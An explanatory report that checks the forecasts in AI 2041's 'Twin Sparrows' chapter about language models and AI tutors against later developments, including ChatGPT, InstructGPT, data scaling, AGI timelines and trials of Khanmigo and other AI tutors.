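# AI 2041's "Twin Sparrows" on language models and AI tutors, compared with what happened after ChatGPT

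## What did "Twin Sparrows" and its commentary predict?

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future*, published in September 2021, is a book of ten short stories about artificial intelligence, each with an essay on the technology behind it. Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science fiction writer, wrote the stories. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and former president of Google China who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, wrote the essays. "Twin Sparrows", the third chapter, follows orphaned twins in Seoul who grow up with AI companions. Lee's commentary explains natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with understanding and producing human language, and then discusses what AI will do in education.

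According to Lee and Chen's accounts in *AI 2041*, Lee began with what he calls a "technology map", a set of estimates of when each technology would mature. He considered how long it would take to gather data and improve the AI, how easily a company could build a product in a given industry, and what regulations or other obstacles might get in the way. Chen then invented characters, settings and plots to fit the map, and Lee added a commentary to each finished story.

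The machines in each story had passed Lee's test of feasibility, so he thought the companions in "Twin Sparrows" were likely to exist. The events in its invented orphanage shouldn't be judged as predictions, because Chen had other aims for the plot. He writes that he wanted to break with the dystopian stereotype and imagine a future in which he and Lee would like to live, and that he values science fiction more for the questions it raises than for any answers.

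### The story

*What If Your Schooling Meant an AI Telling You What To Do?*, an essay by the science writer Heather Zeiger in Mind Matters, describes the plot. Fountainhead Academy in South Korea takes in three-year-old twin boys after a car accident kills their parents. Its head, Kim Chee Yoon, whom the children call Mama Kim, names them Golden Sparrow and Silver Sparrow. She also pioneered the vPal, a personal AI companion that serves as a child's friend, tutor and guide. Children at the academy design their own.

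Golden Sparrow, who is quick and competitive, models his vPal on a favourite superhero and names it Atoman. Atoman turns his studies into games with rewards. According to PUPUWEB's *Book Summary AI 2041 Ten Visions Future*, the boy sees Atoman through special glasses, and Atoman uses his personal data and a ribbon around his wrist that continuously measures his physical state. Silver Sparrow is withdrawn and has a gift for art. A diagnostic AI analyses his eyes, face, voice and body language and estimates an 88.14 percent probability that he has Asperger's syndrome. He takes longer to warm to the idea of a vPal, but eventually creates Solaris, a shapeless, amoeba-like creature.

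By the time the twins are six, the Paks have adopted Golden Sparrow. They believe that "only the best deserves the best," and they adjust and upgrade Atoman whenever they think their son needs pushing. Silver Sparrow is adopted later by Andres and Rei, a transgender couple who admire a picture he entered in a contest. They treat technology as one part of his upbringing. When the families meet for dinner, Rei asks why the Paks let an AI plan their children's future. Mr. Pak answers that no parent will again know a child as well as the child's AI does, which pleases him.

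Things go wrong for Golden Sparrow because Atoman works as intended. The boy likes to win, so Atoman gives him contests, and at one point a simulated girl in his class to compete with. His marks are excellent, but he becomes worse at getting on with people and ends up seeing a psychologist. Mr. Pak finally admits to him that this idea of success has made him miserable. According to tianpan.co's *AI 2041*, a long summary of the book, Golden Sparrow also wrecks one of his brother's artworks out of jealousy. Silver Sparrow finds an online classroom tailored to children with Asperger's "false and fragmented" because he can see the intention behind everything the virtual teachers and pupils do. The twins' vPals reunite them after years apart, a purpose Mama Kim's programmers had built in from the start.

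In "Twin Sparrows", vPals already exist by 2041, and a child may have grown up with one by then. The story therefore gives little reason to treat 2041 as the year Lee and Chen expected such companions to appear. Mind Matters reports the boys' ages but no calendar year. However, the publisher's description of the book lists Seoul among its "2041 settings", and Lee calls the stories a portrait of the world in 2041. If the twins reunite that year, vPals must have been running by the late 2030s at the latest, because Golden Sparrow had Atoman before the Paks adopted him and the brothers then spent years apart. The summary on tianpan.co instead has the twins arriving at the academy in 2041, which would push the ending well into the 2040s. That summary is a poor source for a date, since it presents two of Zeiger's paraphrases as quotations from the book, but even in its chronology vPals are available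 when the children need them.

### Language models and GPT-3

The vPals have to hold a conversation, and in his commentary Lee proposes using a language model for this, a program trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of one.

Given the first six words of "The sparrow flew back to its nest", with each word counted as one token, the program returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.40 for "nest", 0.15 for "tree" and almost nothing for "parliament". Because the next word is "nest", training adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that "nest" would get a slightly higher probability next time. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. It is about 0.92 at a probability of 0.40 and about 0.69 at 0.50. The sentence provides six predictions to train on, one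 for each word after the first. To write new text, the program picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process on the longer text.

The next word of the text is the correct answer, so people don't have to label examples by hand, as they did with earlier methods. This is called self-supervised learning, and it lets developers train on enormous quantities of ordinary writing.

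This kind of prediction can be done by counting. A worked example on melaniemitchell.me, the site of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, counts which word follows which in one sentence by a writer named Kauffman. The word "the" occurs five times and "laws" follows it twice, so a model built from that sentence alone would give "laws" a 40 percent chance after "the". But such a model looks back only one word. In the sentence about the sparrow, it would have only "its" to go on, and almost any noun can follow "its".

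The transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, handles this problem with a mechanism called attention. For each position in the text, the network scores how relevant each earlier token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A well-trained network can give "sparrow" and "flew" a large influence on what comes after "its", which makes "nest" far more likely than "kennel". Principus' *Kai-Fu Lee*, a reader's notes on the book, summarizes Lee's explanation as selective memory, in which the network retains whatever was important and relevant earlier in the text.

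The most advanced system that the commentary discusses at length is GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020. It was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*. An average person would need 500,000 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, according to a comparison repeated by PUPUWEB. By the spring of 2022, systems such as GPT-3 ran many creative and business applications, which Murati (2022), then a senior vice president at OpenAI, described in *Language & Coding Creativity*. In its original form, GPT-3 only continued whatever text a user typed, so a question might produce an answer or three more questions, as on an exam paper. The best model available when Lee wrote about AI tutors therefore could not be relied on to answer a question.

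### The forecasts

Lee's argument about schools starts from teachers' shortage of time. In the version that Principus records, teaching consists of lectures, exercises, examinations and tutoring, all of which take up much of a teacher's day. In Amanpour and Company's *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* (2021), a television interview from the week before the book's publication, Lee also argued from money, saying that every child is different but nobody can afford one teacher per pupil. Lee expected AI to fill this gap. In ITU's *2041 envisioned*, an interview with the United Nations agency for telecommunications, he said that Facebook and TikTok choose content to keep people clicking, and proposed using the same technology to improve learning. He was largely describing a recommendation system that gathers data on a child and optimises for learning, with conversation as its friendly interface.

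Most of the educational claims appear in *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (Lee, 2021), an excerpt that TIME ran in the month the book was published. Part of the excerpt's passage on teachers matches text that Mind Matters quotes from page 119 of the book, in the commentary on "Twin Sparrows". The excerpt, interviews and summaries together contain seven forecasts about education, followed here by four claims about language models.

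1. AI will fit its lessons to the individual child. Lee's example is a way of teaching geometry that helps one pupil learn faster and might fail on a thousand others. In GZERO Media's *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*, he attached a date: in twenty years, each child could have an AI companion teacher.
2. AI will give each pupil different exercises, at that pupil's pace, and will make sure the pupil has mastered a topic before moving on. The exercises can borrow from the child's interests, so that a basketball fan gets arithmetic about basketball.
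3. AI will grade exams and answer common questions, with more precision and patience than human teachers.
4. AI will read a pupil's attention from the face. It will notice what makes the pupils of the eyes dilate or the eyelids droop.
5. Children will talk and learn with lifelike characters. Lee told ITU that toys like Barbie and GI Joe would come to life on phone screens or through virtual and augmented reality glasses. The TIME excerpt promises science lessons with a virtual Albert Einstein by 2041, in a passage about life at home.
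6. Human teachers will become mentors, who look after critical thinking, creativity, empathy and teamwork. Principus adds a second job, which is to direct and program the AI teacher to suit each pupil.
7. Learning will become "much more effective, engaging, and fun".
8. An evolved GPT-3 could become a platform on which tens of thousands of developers build applications, a line from 2021 that Lee quotes in his foreword to the 2024 paperback.
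9. GPT-3 is weak in causal reasoning, abstract thinking, common sense and intentional creativity, as Principus reports.
10. Language models are growing about tenfold a year, and by 2041 a distant descendant, perhaps "GPT-23", will have taken in everything that people have ever written or filmed, according to tianpan.co.
11. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will not arrive by 2041, again according to tianpan.co.

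Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. AI grading can be compared with right answers, or at least with the grades of experienced teachers, and it is easy to find out whether a talking superhero is on sale. The seventh claim matters most, because a school could have every device on the list and teach no better than before. Testing it requires controlled trials, in which some pupils get the AI and similar pupils do not. The ninth describes the weaknesses of a system that already existed in 2021, so it is a forecast only if we add that those weaknesses would last. The eleventh suggests that Lee expected some of them to.

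This report does not count Golden Sparrow's unhappiness as a numbered forecast, because Chen's story is a warning about what ambitious parents might do with a tutor that optimises whatever they ask for, and it gives no date or probability. The story is still relevant to the seventh forecast. Atoman raises the boy's marks and makes study engaging, so he is a success by most measures a school would collect, even though he is unhappy.

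### How to score a forecast for 2041

In his introduction, Lee writes that the stories are based on technologies with a "greater than 80-percent likelihood" of coming to pass by 2041. He says he avoids speculating about fundamental breakthroughs and mostly extends existing technologies, though he concedes that he may overestimate or underestimate some.

Lee's 80 percent probability is a claim about his forecasts as a group more than about any one of them. *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, a review of the book in The World of Chinese, counts over 70 innovations to which he applies the figure. If there were exactly 70, each with an 80 percent chance, about 56 should exist by 2041 and about 14 should not. One failure would prove very little, and a perfect record would suggest that Lee had been too cautious. He also applies the figure to each technology separately, not to a whole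 package such as a vPal, which combines fluent conversation, a lasting record of the child, sensors, glasses and a teaching method. If each of those five had an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of getting all of them would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The actual chance would be higher than that, because progress in one tends to help the others.

A technology that arrives in 2023 meets a forecast of "by 2041", so early arrival can only count in Lee's favour. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, how early it arrives makes no difference. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 that comes true scores 0.04 (lower is better), whether it comes true in two years or in nineteen.

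An early arrival can still show that Lee had the wrong pace in mind, but this depends on how he spread his 80 percent over the twenty years. The simplest assumption is that the chance of arrival is the same every year, which works out at about 7.7 percent a year. This gives a 15 percent chance of arrival within two years of publication, a 33 percent chance within five, and an even chance by the spring of 2030. On that assumption, an arrival in 2023 would be a mild surprise. Lee probably did not think this way, however. His technology map allowed time to gather data, improve systems and build products, which suggests that he put little weight on the first few years and much more on the later ones. The more he did so, the stronger the evidence from an early arrival that he had the pace wrong. Several early arrivals would be stronger evidence still, though not in proportion to their number if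 a single invention led to them all.

Lee's statements can support different definitions of when AI tutors arrive. He presents himself as someone who knows how long a technology takes to get from academic paper to "pervasive product", which is much more than a demonstration. He also told GZERO Media that AI would change education, and a tutor that only a few hundred pupils have tried has not done that. Someone who dates arrival from the first working version will find the book's timeline slow, while someone who waits until most children have a companion teacher may find it fast.

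His rule about breakthroughs also makes his forecasts harder to score. He argues that AI would have a profound effect even with few or no new breakthroughs, so his forecasts are something like a minimum. If a breakthrough brings the tutors early, he can fairly reply that he left breakthroughs out on purpose. But breakthroughs do sometimes happen, and a forecaster who excludes them as a policy will tend to predict progress too late when they do.

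Unlike claims about what AI will do, claims about what it will not do can be refuted early but not confirmed early. Nobody can confirm the forecast that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2041 until that date, but AGI's arrival on any earlier day would refute it. Similarly, Lee writes in the TIME excerpt that a human teacher will clarify things for a confused pupil, confront a complacent one and comfort a frustrated one, which he calls "roles AI cannot play". He gives no date or probability, and a single AI tutor that did any of these well would prove him wrong.

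## How well did the book's account of GPT-3 anticipate ChatGPT and its successors?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, fourteen months after *AI 2041* came out. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while TikTok, the previous record holder, took nine, according to figures Lee showed The Economic Club of New York (2024). GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored in about the bottom tenth. A year later Lee told Fortune (2024) that GPT-4 was "still the gold standard". By October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users.

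Lee had picked the right technology. In *“AI 2041” Co-Author Kai-Fu Lee Talks About AI's Sweeping Future*, an interview by Flannery (2021), he said that natural language would be the next big application of AI after computer vision, and gave the companions in "Twin Sparrows" as an example. His firm had already made four investments in the field and he expected about a dozen more, which is decent evidence that he meant it. His views had also changed somewhat. In WIPO's *From Discovery to Implementation*, he had listed language understanding among three possible sources of the next big breakthrough and given each a 5 to 20 percent chance. On the Sinica Podcast, he had suggested that another breakthrough might take several decades.

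He was much less accurate about timing. In *A.I. vehicles are 20 years away*, a talk for How To Academy in December 2021, he described assistants that could converse, find answers and solve fairly simple business problems, much as a secretary or junior analyst does. He expected them "in the 20-year time frame". Less than a year later, ChatGPT could do a fair amount of this, though unreliably.

### The platform for apps

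Lee's forecast about developers building on an evolved GPT-3 came true, as he writes in his paperback foreword, but much of it had happened before he published it. Chen and Chokshi (2020) reported in *16 Minutes on the News #37* that OpenAI had opened private access to a programming interface for GPT-3 by July 2020. In March 2021, six months before the book came out, OpenAI announced in *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* that more than 300 applications were using the model and that tens of thousands of developers were building on its platform.

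So Lee's number was a current figure when he wrote. His forecast was the "virtuous cycle", in which more developers would lead to a better model, which would attract more developers. He was right about the direction but far too low on the size. OpenAI counted 2 million developers in November 2023 and 4 million in October 2025.

In March 2025 Lee told Bloomberg that AI still lacked its "Windows", according to *彭博社对话李开复* (2025), an account of the interview on the site of his company 01.AI. He compared the Chinese model DeepSeek to the kernel of an operating system, which is of little use to a business without the software around it. 01.AI was selling that software, so he had a commercial interest in making this argument.

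### How GPT-3 became an assistant

A larger GPT-3 would still only have continued whatever text it was given. Instruction tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant through further training, often on human ratings of answers. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described their version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

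OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of the prompts in a set of about 13,000. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers of this kind. Contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned from the rankings to score answers. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person will prefer the first to the second. If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−1), about 73 percent. Finally, the tuned GPT-3 wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the second model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

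The contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Tuning the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers in January 2022 and used much the same method to build ChatGPT.

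Lee doesn't seem to have foreseen this step, though OpenAI had published a version of it for summarizing text in September 2020. He told Flannery that developers could fine-tune large language models, but in 2021 that usually meant fitting a model to one task, such as sorting customer complaints.

Lee's later explanations leave it out as well. In the foreword, he credits the transformer and an abundance of data, and describes models "requiring no human labeling". This is true of GPT-3's original training but not of ChatGPT, which depended on people writing and ranking answers. In New York in February 2024, he again explained generative AI as next-word prediction on all the text in the world. OpenAI got most of the way to a good assistant with the GPT-3 it already had, whereas someone who thinks a good assistant comes from more training text would expect to wait for models trained on a great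 deal more.

### Ten times a year

The tenfold yearly growth in tianpan.co's summary applies to both data and model size, and it fits the history available to Lee. According to Wikipedia, GPT-2 had ten times the parameters and data of GPT-1. The jump in size to GPT-3 was larger still, so ten times a year was a cautious figure for parameters.

The book's estimate of tenfold growth each year was far too high for training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (Brown et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). The table multiplies that number by ten for each year since 2020 and compares the result with two of the larger counts developers have published, for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.

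| Year | Tokens at ten times a year | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion (GPT-3) |
| 2025 | 30,000 trillion | 36 trillion (Qwen3) |
| 2026 | 300,000 trillion | 28.5 trillion (GLM-5) |

Qwen3's count is 120 times GPT-3's, which means growth by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Tenfold yearly growth would have produced a count more than 800 times as large as Qwen3's. The leading American companies keep their counts secret, and theirs may be higher. But a 2026 model with ten times as much data as GLM-5 would have only about a thousandth of what tenfold yearly growth requires.

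There was never enough text for training data to keep growing tenfold a year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. That is a thousand times GPT-3's 300 billion, so tenfold annual growth would have used it up in 2023. Adding video would have allowed a few more years of growth, but even a thousand times more data would last only three years. At that rate, training data would reach 3 × 10^32 tokens by 2041, whereas the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would have produced only 10^20 tokens if each had spoken a billion.

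Lee's image of a "GPT-23" that has read everything by 2041 is therefore hard to reconcile with his growth rate. For text, 2041 may even be too late. Qwen3's training data is already about an eighth the size of Epoch AI's estimated stock of text, although AI wrote some of Qwen3's data.

Developers got better results from this smaller amount of data than any Lee described, partly because they found other ways to improve a model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent without any more pretraining.

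Lee had seen the need for something like this. In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, an interview by Gardels about the book, he said that AI might never become truly general unless researchers found a way to make it smarter without just adding data and computing power. I find it hard to fault that view, though he gave no hint that such a method might be only a few years away.

### The list of weaknesses

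The 2024 paperback still includes Lee's list of GPT-3's weaknesses, from causal reasoning to intentional creativity, according to Principus's notes on that edition. Lee added a foreword but seems to have left the commentary on GPT-3 unchanged.

Even in 2020, not everyone agreed with the list. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in an early column on GPT-3 that it was generally good at common sense. Lee told Gardels that such systems often gave answers as good as his own and sometimes gave nonsense, so he and Cowen may have weighed the nonsense differently. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending to an everyday situation, GPT-3 chose correctly 79 percent of the time. By March 2023, GPT-4 did so 95 percent of the time, about as often as people, though a multiple-choice test can't capture all of common sense.

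Lee thought the weaknesses would last. According to Mind Matters' *COSM 2021* (2021), he described AI in general as very poor at common sense, insight and creativity in November 2021, and concluded that it made a good complement for human beings. According to Principus, he wrote in a later chapter of the book that AI cannot create, conceptualize or plan strategically.

Mathematics is a hard test of that claim, because a proof of an open problem can't be copied from the training data. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof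 introduces a completely new construction.

Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in December. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude built an operator that does not, in a five-page paper. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes that paper. Computer proof checkers accepted formal versions of both results.

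After this, it is very hard to argue that language models are weak at abstract thinking or that AI cannot conceptualize. The evidence for creativity is nearly as clear. A defender of Lee could point to the word "intentional" and argue that Claude did not mean to create anything, but that changes a claim about ability into one about inner life.

The proofs are weaker evidence about cause and effect in the physical world, where some prominent researchers still share Lee's doubt. Fortune (2026) reports that Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun favour "world models", which learn how objects move and respond to force, or let an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Both run companies that build them. Language models already have some ability in this area. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra control of a simulated humanoid,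 and it succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

Lee told ITU that bots match patterns without self-awareness or emotion. Evidence about Hilbert spaces doesn't show whether he was right.

### A dozen breakthroughs

Lee argued that AGI was unlikely by 2041, in a passage quoted in full in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*. He wrote that researchers had made little progress on creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking, emotions and consciousness. He thought solving these would probably take a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning, which was unlikely in twenty years because the field had produced only one in over sixty.

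On those premises, "unlikely" is an understatement. If breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of one every sixty years, the chance of twelve or more in twenty years is about 3 in a quadrillion. The count of one is doubtful, since a month after publication Lee described large self-supervised language models to Flannery as "another breakthrough". But counting two would still leave the chance negligible, because the argument depends on the assumption that a dozen are needed.

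Lee's earlier list gives a reason to doubt that number. In *The Art of AI*, published by Project Syndicate as the decade began, he named the abilities that AGI would require, including language understanding, learning across many domains and learning from a small number of examples. Within months, GPT-3 was picking up new tasks in many domains from a few examples in its prompt, using much the same design as GPT-2 at a larger scale. If one method can deliver several abilities on such a list, counting the abilities is a poor way to estimate how many breakthroughs are needed.

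Lee's forecast about AGI remains open. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's best public model scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Models still fail at more than half of these projects, but with fifteen years to go, Lee's forecast looks unlikely to hold if AGI means matching people across most intellectual tasks. His own standard was matching human intelligence "in every way", including emotions and consciousness, and he may never be proved wrong by that standard because nobody knows how to test for them.

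### Lee's later views

In the foreword, written in the summer of 2023, Lee compares himself to Tocqueville, who sensed in January 1848 that a revolution was coming but did not know how large it would be. "But even I could not know how explosive it would be," Lee writes. He adds that AGI has not yet arrived, because the models cannot do everything that humans can.

That September he was less cautious than the book. He told TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved" AGI and that by others it was within grasp, though in 2018 he had called it decades away. This doesn't necessarily contradict the book, since TIME defined AGI as performing most cognitive tasks, rather than all tasks, better than a human. By February 2024 he was telling The Economic Club of New York that AI had gone from human level to far beyond it "in merely two years", and that society was not ready because "it's just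 happening too fast".

He had founded 01.AI by then and was talking up a market he was selling to, so these remarks may be a little exaggerated. More recently, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), a podcast recorded in 2025, he said he was surprised by how far transformer scaling and reinforcement learning had come, both of which his 2021 forecasts had undervalued. He also predicted that AI would do Nobel-level work within three to four years.

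In his defence, Lee had warned in the TIME excerpt that people often overestimate what technology can do in five years and underestimate what it can do in twenty. With language models, he made the less common mistake of underestimating what they could do within five years.

### Other forecasters

Many experts expected slower progress than Lee did. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson admits that he once thought superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away, and that he should have taken more seriously the chance of civilization-altering AI within a decade. Forecasters kept underestimating AI after ChatGPT, even with far more evidence and much shorter horizons. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public missed by the most, while AI experts did better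 but still underestimated progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had himself predicted a score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

But some people made better predictions than Lee from the same information. In an early essay on GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that governments and companies could easily afford to make such models much larger, and that the models could also become much more powerful because GPT was an old design with known flaws. The second point left room for improvements unrelated to data.

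Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, came closest to anticipating ChatGPT. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, a month before *AI 2041*, and wrote it as a history of the next five years. For 2022, he predicted that companies would fine-tune large models to answer questions correctly and hold engaging conversations, and that the chatbots would be fun but erratic. For 2023, he predicted enormous hype and a public argument over whether the models had common sense. He made these predictions without inside knowledge of ChatGPT, by asking year by year what developers would do next with the models they had, and fine-tuning was an obvious answer.

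Kokotajlo also expected some advances later than they came. He predicted that AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Meta announced its Diplomacy-playing AI, Cicero, in November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT came out. Cicero had ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league.

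## Do AI tutors now do what the story's companions do, and do pupils learn more?

In March 2023, Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons and exercises, released Khanmigo, probably the best-known AI tutor in American schools. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same day. According to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, OpenAI's leaders had approached the founder, Sal Khan, in the summer of 2022, hoping that he could show what the technology was good for. In a 2023 TED talk, Khan promised "every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor". This is close to Lee's forecast of a companion teacher for each child, but Lee expected it to take twenty years.

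### Khanmigo in use

Khanmigo is a chat window next to Khan Academy's exercises. Khan Academy instructs the model to reply with hints and questions instead of answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives an example in which a pupil gives 48 as the area of a triangle. Khanmigo asks how the pupil got this. The pupil replies "6 x 8", and Khanmigo explains that this is the area of a rectangle and asks what to do next for a triangle.

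The early version of Khanmigo was bad at arithmetic. In February 2024 a Wall Street Journal reporter found that it got subtractions such as 343 minus 17 wrong, and that it usually failed to correct itself when asked to check. A language model predicts the digits of an answer instead of calculating them, so Khan Academy began sending numerical problems to an ordinary calculator. Khan writes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the models themselves are now far better at maths. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana, tried Khanmigo when it first came out but no longer uses it. She found that it frustrated her pupils because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer.

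Khanmigo is cheap. The programme that Oreopoulos and Low studied cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. Figures for how many people use Khanmigo are less reliable. Quimby gives a figure of more than 700,000 in *Khanmigo Was 'a Non-Event.' What's Next for AI Tutors*, a developer's blog post. That would be less than half a percent of the 155 million people who, according to Fortune, have registered with Khan Academy.

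Most pupils who have Khanmigo seldom use it. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils in Tennessee middle schools with records of their exercises in 2025–26. They found that 96 percent had written to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39 percent of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, 13 percent were replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer, and 9 percent were off the subject. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The bare answers may be a weaker sign of disengagement than they seem, since a tutor that asks short questions will get short replies.

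Khan said in 2026 that for a lot of students Khanmigo was "a non-event". He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to ask for help, which most of them won't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said that students aren't great at asking questions. Khan later objected when people took his remark to mean that AI tutoring had failed, because he had been talking about the first version. As pupils practise, the new version prompts them to explain how they got an answer.

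This may help. Khan Academy had made a smaller change in January 2026, when it set the chat window to open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable difference in how often pupils wrote to Khanmigo.

General chatbots now have similar features. ChatGPT's Study Mode coaches students through a problem step by step, and Guided Learning in Google's Gemini does much the same. Both came out in the summer of 2025, and a student who just wants the answer can turn them off.

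### How close are these products to a vPal?

Companies now sell most of the parts of a vPal, but nobody sells them together. Conversation is the most developed part. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, could use in 2025–26. Pupils can have spoken conversations with a cartoon avatar of their own teacher, and the tutor also works in Spanish and six other languages.

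Software that adapts to a child's pace is older than language models. Khan Academy imports each pupil's latest test scores and chooses exercises to match. The Hechinger Report describes a newer tutor that adjusts the difficulty of problems to each student. In an after-school online course, students who used it did better on the final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence of problems.

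Progress in tailoring lessons to children's interests has been slower. Any chatbot will use basketball examples to teach fractions if a pupil asks, but DiCerbo, who had hoped AI would personalize lessons to pupils' needs and interests, says this hasn't happened.

Lee describes an AI teacher that notices drooping eyelids. Law and public distaste are bigger obstacles to this than the technology, which was feasible before he wrote about it. In 2018 a school in Hangzhou, China, installed classroom cameras that scanned pupils' faces and classified their expressions. The main AI tutors don't do this, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

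No child yet has a tutor that remembers years of their schooling. ChatGPT can draw on a user's past conversations, but Khanmigo is less than four years old. Oreopoulos and Low mention memory of the student as a feature that might get pupils to use it more.

| Feature of the vPal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Exists |
| Lessons at the child's pace | Exists |
| Lessons built on the child's interests | Exists but little used |
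| Reading faces and attention | Exists, but the EU bans reading emotions in schools |
| A character the child designs | Exists in companion apps, with limits for minors |
| Use from age three | Exists in some toys, though not in the main tutors |
| Memory over years of schooling | Absent |

### What the trials found

Lee also expected children to learn more. Trials usually measure learning gains in standard deviations, which compare the change in test scores with the ordinary spread of scores. A gain of 0.26 moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Human tutoring produces an average gain of about 0.3, according to Oreopoulos and Low. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites a median gain of 0.10 for randomized trials of school programmes.

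In an early trial in Turkey in 2023–24, Tech & Learning reports, Hamsa Bastani's team worked with nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11. One group practised maths without AI. A second used "GPT Base", which worked much like ChatGPT and would give away answers. A third used "GPT Tutor", whose prompt told GPT-4 to help pupils find the answer themselves. GPT Base raised scores during practice by 48 percent, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. But when the pupils later sat an exam without AI, the GPT Base group did 17 percent worse than the group that had practised without it, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as that group.

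Oreopoulos and Low's much longer trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these pupils used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the sessions, while other grades kept their usual mixture of teaching, worksheets and other software. Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

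In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers a figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. Oreopoulos and Low get this figure, in effect, by dividing the second year's gain (0.084) by the share of pupils still in the remedial sessions (about 0.6). This calculation assumes that pupils who had left the sessions were no longer benefiting. If they were still benefiting, 0.14 is too high.

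There is little sign that the AI was responsible for the gains. Pupils gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. Eames and colleagues studied Khan Academy without Khanmigo and found similar gains, about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used their practice time most efficiently.

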